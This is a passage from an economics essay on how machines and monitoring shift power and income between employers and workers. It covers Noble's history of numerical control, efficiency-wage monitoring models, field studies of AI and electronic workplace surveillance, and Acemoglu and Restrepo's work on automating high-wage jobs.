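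Noble also asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators couldn't write their own programs, since many of the programs were simple. They said operators would not know how to set cutting speeds. Noble pointed out that the same operators set them on ordinary machines. The managers then said operators could not understand the programming language, and Noble replied that operators often read the punched tape to see what was coming. The managers agreed and smiled at each other, and one admitted that they did not want operators to write the programs.

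A study of British factories in 1968 by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, suggests that the choice of system affected machinists' control and pay. Christenson found only six machines that used record-playback. On those, and on others that workers could program by hand, machinists kept control of the whole process and stayed on the same pay scale. Six machines is a small sample, and shops with strong unions may have been more willing to buy them.

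Stopping workers from pacing themselves raises output as well as management's power, which makes the two hard to separate. Bethlehem Steel said it asked General Electric for an automatic grinding machine because operators limited themselves to a fixed number of finished steel rolls a day. A machine that produced more rolls would look like a gain in capability. Noble objects to calling it that, because a gun in the hands of a company's strikebreakers could also improve the balance sheet. The comparison is extreme, but extra output is as ambiguous here as it was in Clark's mills. The mill owners paid more for the extra effort, while Bethlehem apparently wanted a machine because its workers refused to work harder.

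### The case for numerical control

Noble's critics can base their best argument on his own concession that neither a machinist nor a recording of a machinist's movements could make some of the aircraft parts the Air Force wanted. These parts had complicated curves, which required a machine to move the cutter along four or five axes at once, often through metals that were hard to cut. The Air Force would have needed numerical control to make them even if it had cared nothing about unions.

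Record-playback had other weaknesses at the time. A machinist following a template copied the template's errors onto the tape, and the motors that moved the machine introduced small errors during both recording and playback. The equipment had about two hundred electronic tubes, which worried factory managers. Numerical control also promised larger savings on making and storing jigs and templates. And because the Air Force was paying for the numerical control machines, a contractor had reason to accept one regardless of its views on machinists.

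Noble replies that engineers could have fixed most of these faults, and that numerical control had worse ones. Machinists could already make more than 90 percent of the parts that the metalworking industry needed, so the demand for five-axis cutting explains only a small share of the market. The Air Force spent ten years and a great deal of money making numerical control work, while the developers of record-playback had to sell it as an unfinished prototype.

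This reply explains why a better version of record-playback never had a fair trial, but the unequal treatment came mainly from the Air Force, which did not employ the machinists. Its officers liked the idea of tighter command over production, but they also wanted complex aircraft, and parts that any contractor in the country could make from the same tape. Noble never claimed that labor control was the only reason for the choice. In his 1979 essay, he says he emphasizes control because other accounts usually leave it out, and he gives a large role to engineers who simply loved mathematics and automation.

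Historians have disagreed about Noble's *Forces of Production*. One reviewer predicted it would become a classic, according to the obituary *David F. Noble* (2011). The labor historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, thought the book's dogmatism hurt its argument, and saw a gap between what the military and corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but complained that Noble was careless about chronology and neglected economic explanations. Noble wrote in a later preface that he had intended the book as a contribution to the labor movement.

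In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor. Kuttner said that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, and that most tool-and-die firms had fewer than ten employees. In these shops an experienced machinist usually did the programming as well as the cutting. Kuttner had never seen a shop switch to these machines successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he considered the result the opposite of deskilling. He agreed that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting.

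James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, answered with a 1983 survey by the trade journal *American Machinist*. Plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines, which rules out Kuttner's 90 percent figure if it refers to small firms. But the same plants had 60 percent of all machine tools, so numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than other equipment, and the smallest shops were increasing their share. Noble had argued that the expense and complexity of the Air Force's system kept small firms out. That may have been true in 1960, but it was much less true by 1983.

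Kuttner's letter describes one businessman's experience, and it fits the theory of a control motive better than it first seems. The owner of a ten-person shop works beside the machinists and can see how fast they work. A company with thousands of employees has more to gain from moving decisions from the shop floor to an office. The same machine could therefore deskill workers at one company and add to their skills at another.

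### Who ran the machines

Even in large plants, the machines disappointed managers who had expected to do without machinists. The first ones were installed in hot, dirty factories, where electrical noise interfered with their controls. According to Noble, they stood idle about 80 percent of the time in 1959. Programming mistakes could wreck a part or the machine itself.

Nobody could say with confidence whether the machines saved money. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, found that companies usually justified buying them mainly by the labor they would save, and probably overstated the saving. For example, a shop might value an hour of labor at $20, counting $8 in wages and $12 for rent, managers and other overhead. A machine that saves the hour saves the $8, but the company still pays most of the $12. Researchers at Berkeley had concluded in 1968 that aerospace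 companies could use the machines economically for a surprisingly limited range of work.

Cutting metal was also hard to plan from an office. Drills wandered, cutters wore down, and castings bent when an operator clamped them, so somebody had to watch and adjust. The machines were so expensive that a crash was a serious loss. Noble found that many companies first put unskilled people on the machines, saw their mistake, and moved the jobs into a higher grade. Some assigned their best machinists and paid them a premium, but kept the official grade low in the hope that the job would later need less skill.

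Operators also continued to limit the pace of work. The machines had a dial that let them slow the programmed speed, and in many shops Noble found all the dials set to 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 percent of the intended speed. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments needed to produce good parts. Strikes over pay on the new machines were common in the 1960s, and one closed General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month.

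Later machines had small computers attached, so an operator could change a program on the spot. Noble compared how two similar plants used them in the late 1970s. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed at night, the machine might stand idle until the programmers came in. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited the programs and saved the improved version after a programmer approved it. A programmer there was happy with this and said the operator "knows best".

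The Norwegian metalworkers' union was powerful. It had hired government computer scientists to study the new systems, and its own representative examined each one before the company installed it. Noble admits that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway. The comparison relies on visits and interviews rather than measurements of output, but it does show that managers at Lynn could choose who was allowed to edit the programs.

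### Deskilling after the three cases

Noble accepted much of Braverman's account of what managers wanted, but thought Braverman tended to assume they got it. The criticism is fair for both numerical control and the self-acting mule. In both cases, employers or their allies expected a machine to end the employers' dependence on skilled men, but decades later the men were still employed and still bargaining over pay.

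The minders' history also supports Guy and Skott's criticism that Braverman conflated skill with power. According to Lazonick, the minders lost much of their craft but kept their authority over the piecers, and their unions grew stronger. McCormick's molders were still better than the machine at making castings, but they lost their union. An employer may therefore gain little by deskilling workers, and can defeat them even if the attempt to deskill them fails.

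A defender of Braverman could answer that a few machines are too small a sample to test a theory about a whole century. Brecher (1978), in *Uncovering the Hidden History of the American Workplace*, describes how managers took control of American industrial production from nineteenth-century craft workers. Managers could lose many fights over single machines and still win in the long run. But if so, the theory is much less useful for predicting the effects of a particular machine.

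Braverman's claim about motive has stronger evidence, and one of Noble's examples supports it better than any of the engineers' quotations. A company let a group of workers run numerically controlled machines without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts, and learn some programming. They scrapped fewer parts, took fewer days off and were less likely to quit. The union asked to extend the arrangement to other departments and plants, and after a few years the company ended it. Management said that paying these workers' bonus to everybody would cost too much. The union's business agent, who had supported the experiment from the start, said that the company was losing control over its workforce.

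## How monitoring moves income from workers to employers

The company in Noble's last example gave up an arrangement that worked well without foremen or punch clocks. Both cost money, so the change looks wasteful unless supervision benefited the company in some way besides raising output. *The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) models one possible benefit, which is that closer monitoring lets an employer pay less for the same work.

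### The wage that keeps people working

Each worker in the model chooses whether to work or shirk. Working takes effort, which costs the worker the equivalent of e in money. The employer cannot see effort, and the firm is too large for anyone to pick out one person's output, so the employer pays for supervisors, cameras or computers. An amount m of monitoring per worker catches a shirker with probability q(m), which rises with m, but by less and less. A worker caught shirking gets no pay, and the employer cannot impose anything worse, such as a fine.

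A worker who makes the effort ends up with the wage minus its cost, w − e. A shirker escapes notice with probability 1 − q, so can expect (1 − q)w. People will therefore work only if

w − e ≥ (1 − q)w, which simplifies to w ≥ e/q(m).

The lowest wage that satisfies this condition is an efficiency wage, and it falls as q rises. The employer can therefore get the same work by paying more or monitoring more. It adds monitoring until another dollar spent on it saves only a dollar in wages.

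Suppose effort costs the worker $10 an hour, and an extra $5 of monitoring raises the chance of catching a shirker from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Dollars an hour | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 20 | 12.50 | −7.50 |
| Worker's gain after effort | 10 | 2.50 | −7.50 |
| Extra monitoring | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Employer's cost per worker | 20 | 17.50 | −2.50 |

The employer gains $2.50 and the worker loses $7.50, so together they are $5 worse off. That $5 pays for monitoring that added no output, since the worker was already working at the old wage. The employer buys it anyway because it saves the employer $7.50 in wages.

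Acemoglu and Newman call monitoring partly "rent-seeking", meaning that firms spend resources to take income from others rather than to produce more. They prove that firms left to themselves never maximize output minus the costs of effort and monitoring. Taxing profits to subsidize wages would raise this net output, provided that workers caught shirking did not get the subsidy, but the firms' owners would be worse off.

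The worker can't credibly offer to give up $3 an hour in exchange for the employer dropping the extra monitoring, even though the deal would leave both better off. At the resulting wage of $17, with a q of only 0.5, the worker would prefer to shirk. A worker with savings could hand over a deposit and forfeit it if caught shirking, but the model assumes that workers don't have the money.

A minimum wage or a union contract that kept pay at $20 would remove the reason for the extra monitoring. Some people could also lose their jobs if it made hiring more expensive. Acemoglu and Newman show that such a rule may still raise total net output, or lower it only slightly, because firms waste less on supervision.

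The model was built partly to explain why the United States and Canada had more managers per worker than Italy, Spain, Japan or Norway from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. The ratio also rose quickly in both North American countries. Pay for less skilled Americans fell over roughly the same period, and the model predicts that employers will monitor more when pay falls. These facts support the model only weakly, because countries define managers differently and managers do much besides catch shirkers.

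### When workers have better offers

The example assumes that the worker has no alternative worth more than $2.50 an hour after the cost of effort. If another employer offered a job worth $5, the wage could not fall below $15. A q of two thirds would be enough to keep the worker from shirking at that wage, so further monitoring would gain the employer nothing. If the other job were worth $10, the employer could not cut the wage at all.

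Cheaper monitoring could even raise pay in a labor market where firms compete for every available worker. Under full employment in the model, firms bid up wages until the cost of a worker, including monitoring, equals the revenue the worker adds. If monitoring then became cheaper, competition would raise wages by the amount saved. Workers who cannot easily leave therefore lose the most income to monitoring.

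Workers with good alternatives also fear dismissal less. In the original efficiency-wage model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), unemployment benefits reduce the penalty for being fired, so firms must pay more to prevent shirking. Acemoglu and Newman find that firms monitor less in a strong job market, because they already have to pay high wages, which workers don't want to lose, and because supervisors become expensive too. These two effects outweigh the incentive to monitor more when workers fear dismissal less.

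### How AI changes the calculation

A foreman can watch only a few people at once, so q may have an upper limit, however much the firm spends. If the limit is 0.5, no employer in the example can get work done for less than $20 an hour. Software that records every scan or keystroke can remove the limit. An employer would pay up to $7.50 an hour for software that raised q to 0.8, and the total would fall by the amount the employer paid.

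Acemoglu (2021) argues in *Harms of AI* that companies and governments are using AI to gain power over workers and citizens, and that the harm comes from these uses rather than from the nature of the technology. He also says there is no conclusive evidence that the costs are imminent or substantial.

AI can also save money on monitoring itself. Suppose the firm spends $4 an hour on supervisors to reach a q of 0.5, and software reaches 0.8 for $3. The employer gains $8.50 an hour and the worker loses $7.50, so their combined income rises by $1. The employer has a capability motive, because it would have bought the software even if pay had stayed the same, but $7.50 of its $8.50 in extra profit is a transfer gain.

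The model also makes the strong assumption that employers never mistake an honest worker for a shirker. Suppose that the system wrongly flags one honest worker in five, and that anyone it flags goes unpaid. Honest work is now less rewarding, so the wage must rise to e divided by the difference between the rates at which shirkers and honest workers are flagged, or 10/(0.8 − 0.2), which is $16.67. But the employer pays it to only four workers in five, so its average cost is $13.33, 83 cents more than if the software never flagged honest workers. A wrongly flagged worker loses the full $16.67. In practice, such a worker is more likely to lose a bonus or the job than pay already earned, but the employer still bears only part of the cost of its mistakes.

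*Worker surveillance capital, labour share and productivity* (Askenazy, 2020) models how surveillance may affect wages, profits and productivity over decades. A firm divides a fixed amount of capital between productive equipment and surveillance. At first, surveillance technology is too poor to be worth buying, and wages, profits and productivity all grow at the same rate. Once the technology passes a threshold, the firm starts moving capital from production to surveillance. Profits then grow faster, even though productivity grows more slowly.

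With the numbers Askenazy chose, productivity growth falls from about 2.5 to 1.3 percent a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 54 percent in a decade. Wages keep growing for about twelve years and then drop. After 22 years, workers will accept no more stress relative to their pay, and the firm starts moving capital back into production. The figures for the first decade resemble what happened in the United States, but many other explanations fit that slowdown, and Askenazy does not measure how much firms spend on surveillance.

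### Power-biased technological change

Workers in Acemoglu and Newman's model either work or shirk, so monitoring cannot make them work harder than before. *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) lets effort vary. Power-biased technological change alters how much power different groups of workers have, whether or not it alters the skills the work needs.

Skott and Guy's model has two groups of equally productive workers. New technology lets firms monitor one group more closely but not the other, so workers in that group are more likely to lose their jobs if they slack. The outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute one group's work for the other's (the elasticity of substitution). When this elasticity is low, firms need the two kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. The table shows the effect of raising monitoring of one group from the bottom to the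 top of the range that Skott and Guy consider plausible.

| | Effort of monitored group | Their pay | Their unemployment | Pay of other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| After, elasticity about 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

The monitored workers try harder in every case, but their pay rises substantially only if the elasticity is high. If it is very low, firms have little use for the extra effort unless they also get more from the other group, so the monitored group's work loses value. The monitored workers' pay falls by more than 40 percent and unemployment rises, while the other group's pay nearly doubles.

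When the elasticity is 1, the monitored workers are better off even after counting their extra effort, because monitoring reduces the shirking that had kept both output and employment low. As in Clark's mills, giving the employer more power does not always make workers poorer.

The usual explanation for rising inequality in the late twentieth century is skill-biased technological change, the idea that computers made skilled workers more productive, so employers wanted more of them and paid them more. Skott and Guy's model can also produce a widening gap in pay and employment. But it also predicts that lower-paid people will work harder, sometimes for less money, and a higher demand for skill gives no reason to expect that. Skott and Guy cite evidence that work did become more intense.

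That evidence favors their account but doesn't prove it. Weaker unions could also have made people work harder. Skott and Guy also knew of no estimate of the elasticity between groups with different amounts of power, though they infer from estimates for skill groups that it is probably below 1. They don't claim to explain the whole rise in inequality.

### Servers and truck drivers

Field studies can show whether monitoring adds to output. In one of the best, *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect theft by servers, who sometimes pocket a customer's cash and cancel the sale in the computer. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the servers responsible for the most blatant cases.

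The software company's installation team worked its way around the country, so each restaurant's installation date had little to do with how much theft it had. The researchers could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just installed the software with changes at those still waiting for it.

Detected theft fell by 22 percent, or only $24 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by about 7 percent, or $2,975 a week. Sales of drinks, which have high profit margins, rose by about 10.5 percent. Average tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from 14.8 percent, which suggests that service improved. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from dishonest staff leaving. Pierce and his coauthors think servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling because better sales and service brought them larger tips.

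It is unclear how much of the new revenue came from extra sales. The software caught only obvious theft, so some of the money could be cash that servers had been keeping. If all of it came from extra sales, servers would earn about $440 more a week per restaurant in tips at ordinary rates. If all of it had been stolen before, they lost nearly $3,000 a week, and the software only moved income to the owners, just as stopping yarn theft moved income to merchants. Few people would object to that transfer. Servers with no record of theft also got about two more hours of work a week, so honest workers may well have benefited either way.

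Truck drivers responded to monitoring in a more dangerous way. Federal rules limit their hours to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) describes a limit of 11 hours' driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by at least 10 hours off. Drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made cheating easy, until December 2017, when the government began requiring most of them to use electronic logging devices. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, officials expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

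Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this with records of millions of inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small carriers with large ones, many of which already had the devices. They report in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the worst violations of the hours rules fell by about 36 percent soon after the requirement began, and by more than half once officials enforced it strictly.

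Crashes rose 11.6 percent among independent owner-operators and 9 percent among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving also rose, especially at smaller carriers that were new to the devices. Scott told FreightWaves, in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that drivers had to work faster because the rule had reduced their productivity. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles had a reason to speed once they could no longer drive beyond their permitted hours.

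The study covers less than a year of the new rule, and drivers may have adapted later. The government imposed the devices for safety, so the study isn't evidence about employers' motives. But it shows that monitoring can work as intended on what it measures and still make the overall result worse. Servers could make up their lost income by selling more drinks, which suited their employers, while truckers could make it up by speeding.

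Evidence from call centers is more favorable to monitoring. In two field studies of electronic monitoring, *The Invisible Eye?* found that employees who were assessed more often handled calls better.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found practically no relationship between monitoring and performance. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more stressed. The average effect on performance could be near zero even if there were large gains in some workplaces and losses in others.

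The way employers monitor may explain some of the variation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. An employer would have little reason to buy such monitoring just to improve work, but might still profit if it could use the monitoring to hold down pay.

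### AI assessment and longer hours

AI makes it cheap to judge work that once needed a human reader. For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Each caption in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. The experiment took place in November 2024 with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those now available.

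People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a human grader, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each. They pasted in text for 20 percent of captions, compared with 10 percent in the other group. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption. ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human, while the students gave slightly higher grades to those written for ChatGPT.

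When captions were the same length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a human. The researchers conclude that AI assessment increases quantity and lowers quality. If length is part of what makes a caption good, I would put less weight on the loss of quality than they do.

 Length was one of the things the choice of grader changed, so comparing only captions of equal length leaves out part of its effect.

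Grading everything with ChatGPT, however, cost $11.67 and a day of programming, while the students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. An employer could accept somewhat worse captions to save that much money, even with no interest in controlling the people who wrote them.

Monitoring may also lengthen the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used one-day time diaries from more than 120,000 Americans outside the technology sector, recorded between 2004 and 2023. They estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people in a highly exposed occupation (at the 75th percentile) worked 3.75 more hours a week, relative to people in a less exposed one (at the 25th).

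That is a surprisingly large effect for ChatGPT's first year. If half the workers in the more exposed occupation used such tools, and nobody in the other did, the users would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce it. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether workers used it, so other changes in those occupations may account for some of the increase.

To isolate the effect of monitoring, Jiang and colleagues studied the sudden move to remote work in 2020, when many employers adopted software to track staff at home. Among occupations that people could do remotely, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring, particularly to tools that direct and evaluate workers. This comes closer to testing the monitoring model, though occupations that are easy to monitor may have differed in other ways during the pandemic.

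Hourly pay was also higher in the more exposed occupations, so the extra hours were not simply unpaid work. The researchers think AI made some workers more productive, which gave them a reason to work longer. But hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, or where firms competed so hard for customers that they had little surplus to share with staff. The first result fits the prediction that workers with few alternatives keep less of the gain.

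### Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer

Employers can also use a monitoring system against a union that might raise wages. According to workers in a study by the sociologist Teke Wiggin, Amazon did this at a warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union sought to represent the staff in 2021. Amazon already used algorithms and handheld devices there to assign work, track its pace and help discipline workers.

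Managers found new uses for the system during the campaign, according to Boguslaw's (2025) report on Wiggin's study. They sent anti-union messages through the devices, along with questions that workers believed were meant to identify union supporters. At "captive audience" meetings, where managers argued against the union during working hours, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. This reminded workers who might have spoken up that the company was keeping track of them.

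Amazon also made the work easier for a time, a tactic Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". An employer that enforces its pace through software can relax it quickly across a whole warehouse and tighten it again later. Employers have long improved conditions during union campaigns, but an employer that relied on foremen would have had to persuade each of them to go easier on workers.

The pandemic gave Amazon other advantages that had little to do with algorithms. New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) says that the union had to rely on phone calls and Zoom instead of mass meetings, in a new warehouse where few people knew each other. Workers complained that Amazon used social distancing as an excuse to keep them further apart. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) list "spacing", the use of technology to make it harder for workers to communicate, as one way employers resist unions.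 At Bessemer, though, distancing also had an obvious medical purpose.

Workers voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. Amazon denied that it had won by intimidation, and said employees had heard far more criticism of the company from the union, politicians and the press than they had from Amazon about the union. It also pointed to its starting pay of about $15 an hour. Labor officials later ordered a new election, chiefly because Amazon had arranged for a mailbox to be placed outside the warehouse, not because of its software.

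Wiggin's study is good evidence of how workers experienced the system, but it cannot show how many votes the system changed. *Who's Got the Power* (2026), from the privacy-rights campaign group EPIC, calls such uses of technology "algorithmic unionbusting" and acknowledges that the practice "can be hard to pin down". A device that assigns tasks can also carry messages about the union, so buying one is weak evidence of an employer's motive. The messages and the timing of the easier pace are stronger evidence, because neither helped to move packages.

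In Acemoglu and Newman's model, employers have less reason to monitor when a union wins higher wages. The model doesn't include the possibility that monitoring helps keep the union out. In that case, an employer can profit from monitoring even if it never catches anyone shirking.

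## Why employers automate jobs that pay above the going rate

An employer can lower the wage it has to pay by monitoring workers more closely, or avoid a high wage by giving the job to a machine. In a paper on automation and rents published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why firms have a reason to automate high-wage jobs even when doing so makes the economy poorer.

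### The firm's costs and the economy's costs

In the model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. The firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it pays, but the cost to the economy of using a worker is the value of what that worker could produce in another job. The wage equals that cost when other employers would pay the worker as much. It is higher when the worker earns a rent, meaning pay above what other employers would offer.

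Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could produce and earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If a machine can do the same work for $25 an hour, the firm saves $5 an hour by replacing the worker. The worker moves to the other job and loses $10 an hour, twice what the firm gains. The economy gains the $20 an hour the worker produces there but uses up $25 an hour on the machine, so it loses $5 an hour overall.

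| Machine's cost per hour | Firm saves | Worker loses | Economy gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $10 | +$5 |
| $21 | $9 | $10 | −$1 |
| $25 | $5 | $10 | −$5 |
| $29 | $1 | $10 | −$9 |
| $31 | Firm doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |

Automation is inefficient here whenever the machine costs between $20 and $30. Acemoglu and Restrepo's general condition is

wμ/ψ > c > wμ̄/ψ.

The base wage, w, is what the worker could earn in a job that pays no rent. This job pays μ times w, and the jobs still held by similar workers pay μ̄ times w on average. A worker produces ψ units an hour, and a machine produces one unit at a cost of c. The first inequality means the machine is cheaper for the firm than the worker. The second means the machine costs more than the economy gives up by using the worker instead. In the example, ψ is 1, wμ is $30 and wμ̄ is $20.

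The table also shows that the machines that barely save the firm money are the worst for the economy. A machine that costs $29 saves the firm $1 but costs the economy $9. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Restrepo called this sort of technology "so-so", meaning it is good enough to replace a worker but saves little. Dizikes gives call-center technology as a possible example. Poor quality has the same effect as a high price. If a phone system costs $21 an hour and drives away $6 of business, its real cost is $27, and the firm will still buy it to avoid paying $30.

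The economy can lose when a firm automates a job that pays above the going rate. A firm that must pay $30 hires people only as long as each adds at least $30 of output, so it hires too few. The economy would gain if more people moved into such jobs from jobs where they add $20, but automation moves people out of the higher-output jobs and into the lower-output ones.

If the extra $10 were danger pay instead of a rent, the $25 machine would save the economy $5 too, because it would spare a worker the risk.

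Firms will choose to automate jobs that pay above the going rate even if inventors don't aim at those jobs. Suppose a $25 machine could replace any of ten equally productive workers, five of whom earn $20 and five $30. The firm will replace only the five who earn $30. Better tools for the remaining workers and faster versions of machines the firm already uses don't cause this kind of loss, because they don't push anyone out of a job that pays above the going rate.

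### Estimating the lost rents

To measure the effect in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country. They compared each group's wages in 1980 and 2016 with its exposure to automation in 49 industries.

The researchers could not directly observe which tasks machines had taken over, so they estimated how much of the fall in each industry's labor share was associated with its use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. They then divided the lost work among groups of workers according to who had done the industry's routine jobs in 1980. By this measure, workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. The average wage of a group that lost 10 percentage points more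 of its tasks fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups, after adjusting for education, sex and shifts between industries.

Some of that fall would happen even without rents, because a group's wages drop when employers need less of its work. The researchers used two methods to isolate the part that came from losing jobs that paid above the going rate.

The first strategy compares workers within each group. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rents, so their wages should fall only because of weaker demand. Better-paid members may also lose a rent, so their wages should fall further, except at the very top if machines still can't do the best-paid tasks. Wages followed this pattern. For each additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost to automation, they fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the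 99th percentile, they fell about as little as at the bottom. The gap implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37 percent more than these workers could get elsewhere, or 28 percent more after adjusting for working conditions. That adjustment uses a 1977 survey, so it misses any later change in how unpleasant the jobs were.

The second strategy measures whether workers in exposed groups moved out of jobs that paid rents. Identifying those jobs by which industries and occupations pay similar people more gives an estimate of 39 percent. Using the pay people lose when they are laid off and find new work gives 20 percent. Quitting also helps identify these jobs, because workers seldom leave a job that pays a rent but have less reason to stay in one whose high pay only makes up for bad conditions. Two measures of quitting give estimates of 28 and 45 percent.

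Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35 percent. With that figure, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Weaker demand for the displaced workers accounts for 42 percentage points, and lost rents account for the other 10. Lost rents are therefore about a fifth of automation's contribution, though Dizikes' article at one point describes them as about a fifth of the whole rise in income inequality. Automation also narrowed pay gaps within the groups it affected, because it removed their best-paid jobs.

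Automation lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by 8 percent. The drop would have been 2.4 percent if these men had not lost rents, meaning pay above the going rate.

### What happened to the productivity gains

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that lost rents offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. A simplified version of their calculation shows where the range comes from. Suppose a worker could earn 100 elsewhere, and a machine could do their current job for 30 percent less than their current wage.

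| Wage in the automated job | Firm saves | Worker loses | Share of saving offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| 135 | 40.5 | 35 | 86% |
| 150 | 45 | 50 | 111% |

The full model, which includes effects on other workers and industries, gives about 60 percent for the first row and 90 percent for the second. In the third, automation makes the economy less productive. The result depends heavily on the size of the rents, and the researchers' estimates range from 19 to 45 percent.

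The result depends just as much on the 30 percent saving, which comes from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also apply it to software and other machinery because they had no comparable data on those technologies. Lost rents in the second row would offset only about half of the gain if machines saved 50 percent, but would exceed the gain if they saved 20 percent.

The 60 to 90 percent estimate means that firms' savings from automation greatly overstated the benefit to the economy as a whole. It is not the share of automation that was wasteful. In the second row, the machine costs 94.5 and the worker could produce 100 elsewhere, so replacing the worker is still slightly better for the economy. Some actual machines must have done better than this average and others worse.

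Automation's cost savings alone would have raised total factor productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but lost rents reduced the gain to between 0.3 and 1.3 percent. The loss was therefore at most 2.7 percentage points, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Acemoglu told Dizikes that targeting high-wage jobs may be one reason for America's weak productivity growth, but these estimates suggest its effect was small.

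Weaker unions and competition from imports may have hurt many of the same workers over the same period. The second strategy avoids part of this problem because it holds the premium in each job fixed and counts only movement between jobs. A union's failure to win a raise would not affect the result, but a factory closing because of imports could. The researchers control for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing, which helps but can't fully separate the effects of factory closures from those of robots.

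They also find some evidence that workers lost more rents early in the period than later, as the model predicts, since firms should automate the highest-rent jobs first. The data end in 2016 and treat only routine work as open to automation, so the estimates can't be assumed to apply to AI, which may have given employers a new set of high-rent jobs to automate.

### High pay is enough

According to the headline of Dizikes' article, firms often use automation "to control certain workers' wages". Acemoglu and Restrepo write that firms automate partly to get rid of rents. But their model doesn't require this motive. A manager who can replace a $30 wage with a $25 machine will buy the machine whether the wage reflects a rent, a scarce skill or a dangerous task.

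The firm would not have bought the machine if this worker had earned the going rate of $20, so the purchase depends on a transfer from the worker and meets the broad definition of a control motive. This is not evidence that the manager wanted to discipline anyone or weaken a union. The owner may not keep the money, because in the model competition passes the saving on to customers through lower prices. A firm that kept its $30 workers out of kindness would have higher costs than its rivals.

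Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries with higher rents automated more, but the same pattern would appear if employers simply wanted to cut costs rather than target well-paid workers.

The model also treats rents as fixed. But a worker who might be replaced by a $25 machine could offer to stay for $24. The firm would save $6 instead of $5, and the worker would lose $6 instead of $10. The economy would lose nothing because the firm wouldn't waste money on the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result doesn't hold if employers and workers always reach efficient bargains like this.

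There are good reasons why they often don't. A national union contract may not let one plant cut pay. A worker on $24 may also have too little to lose to keep up the effort, as in the monitoring model. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a version of that model to explain where rents come from. In it, the markup over the base wage is

μ = 1 + e(1 − P)/P,

where P is the chance of catching a shirker and e is what a shirker can earn on the side, as a fraction of the base wage. If both are 0.5, the markup is 1.5, which gives the $30 wage in the example. If better monitoring raises P to 0.8, the wage falls to $22.50, and the firm no longer wants the $25 machine. Monitoring and automation are thus partly alternatives. An employer that can watch people cheaply has less reason to replace them.

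### Automation as a threat

If wages can fall, the option to automate may save an employer money even if it never installs a machine. Leduc and Liu (2024) build this possibility into a model of booms and recessions. In a boom, workers can usually push for higher pay because firms compete to hire them. But automation also becomes more attractive, which strengthens employers' bargaining position. Wages therefore rise less than they otherwise would, while unemployment and job openings vary more.

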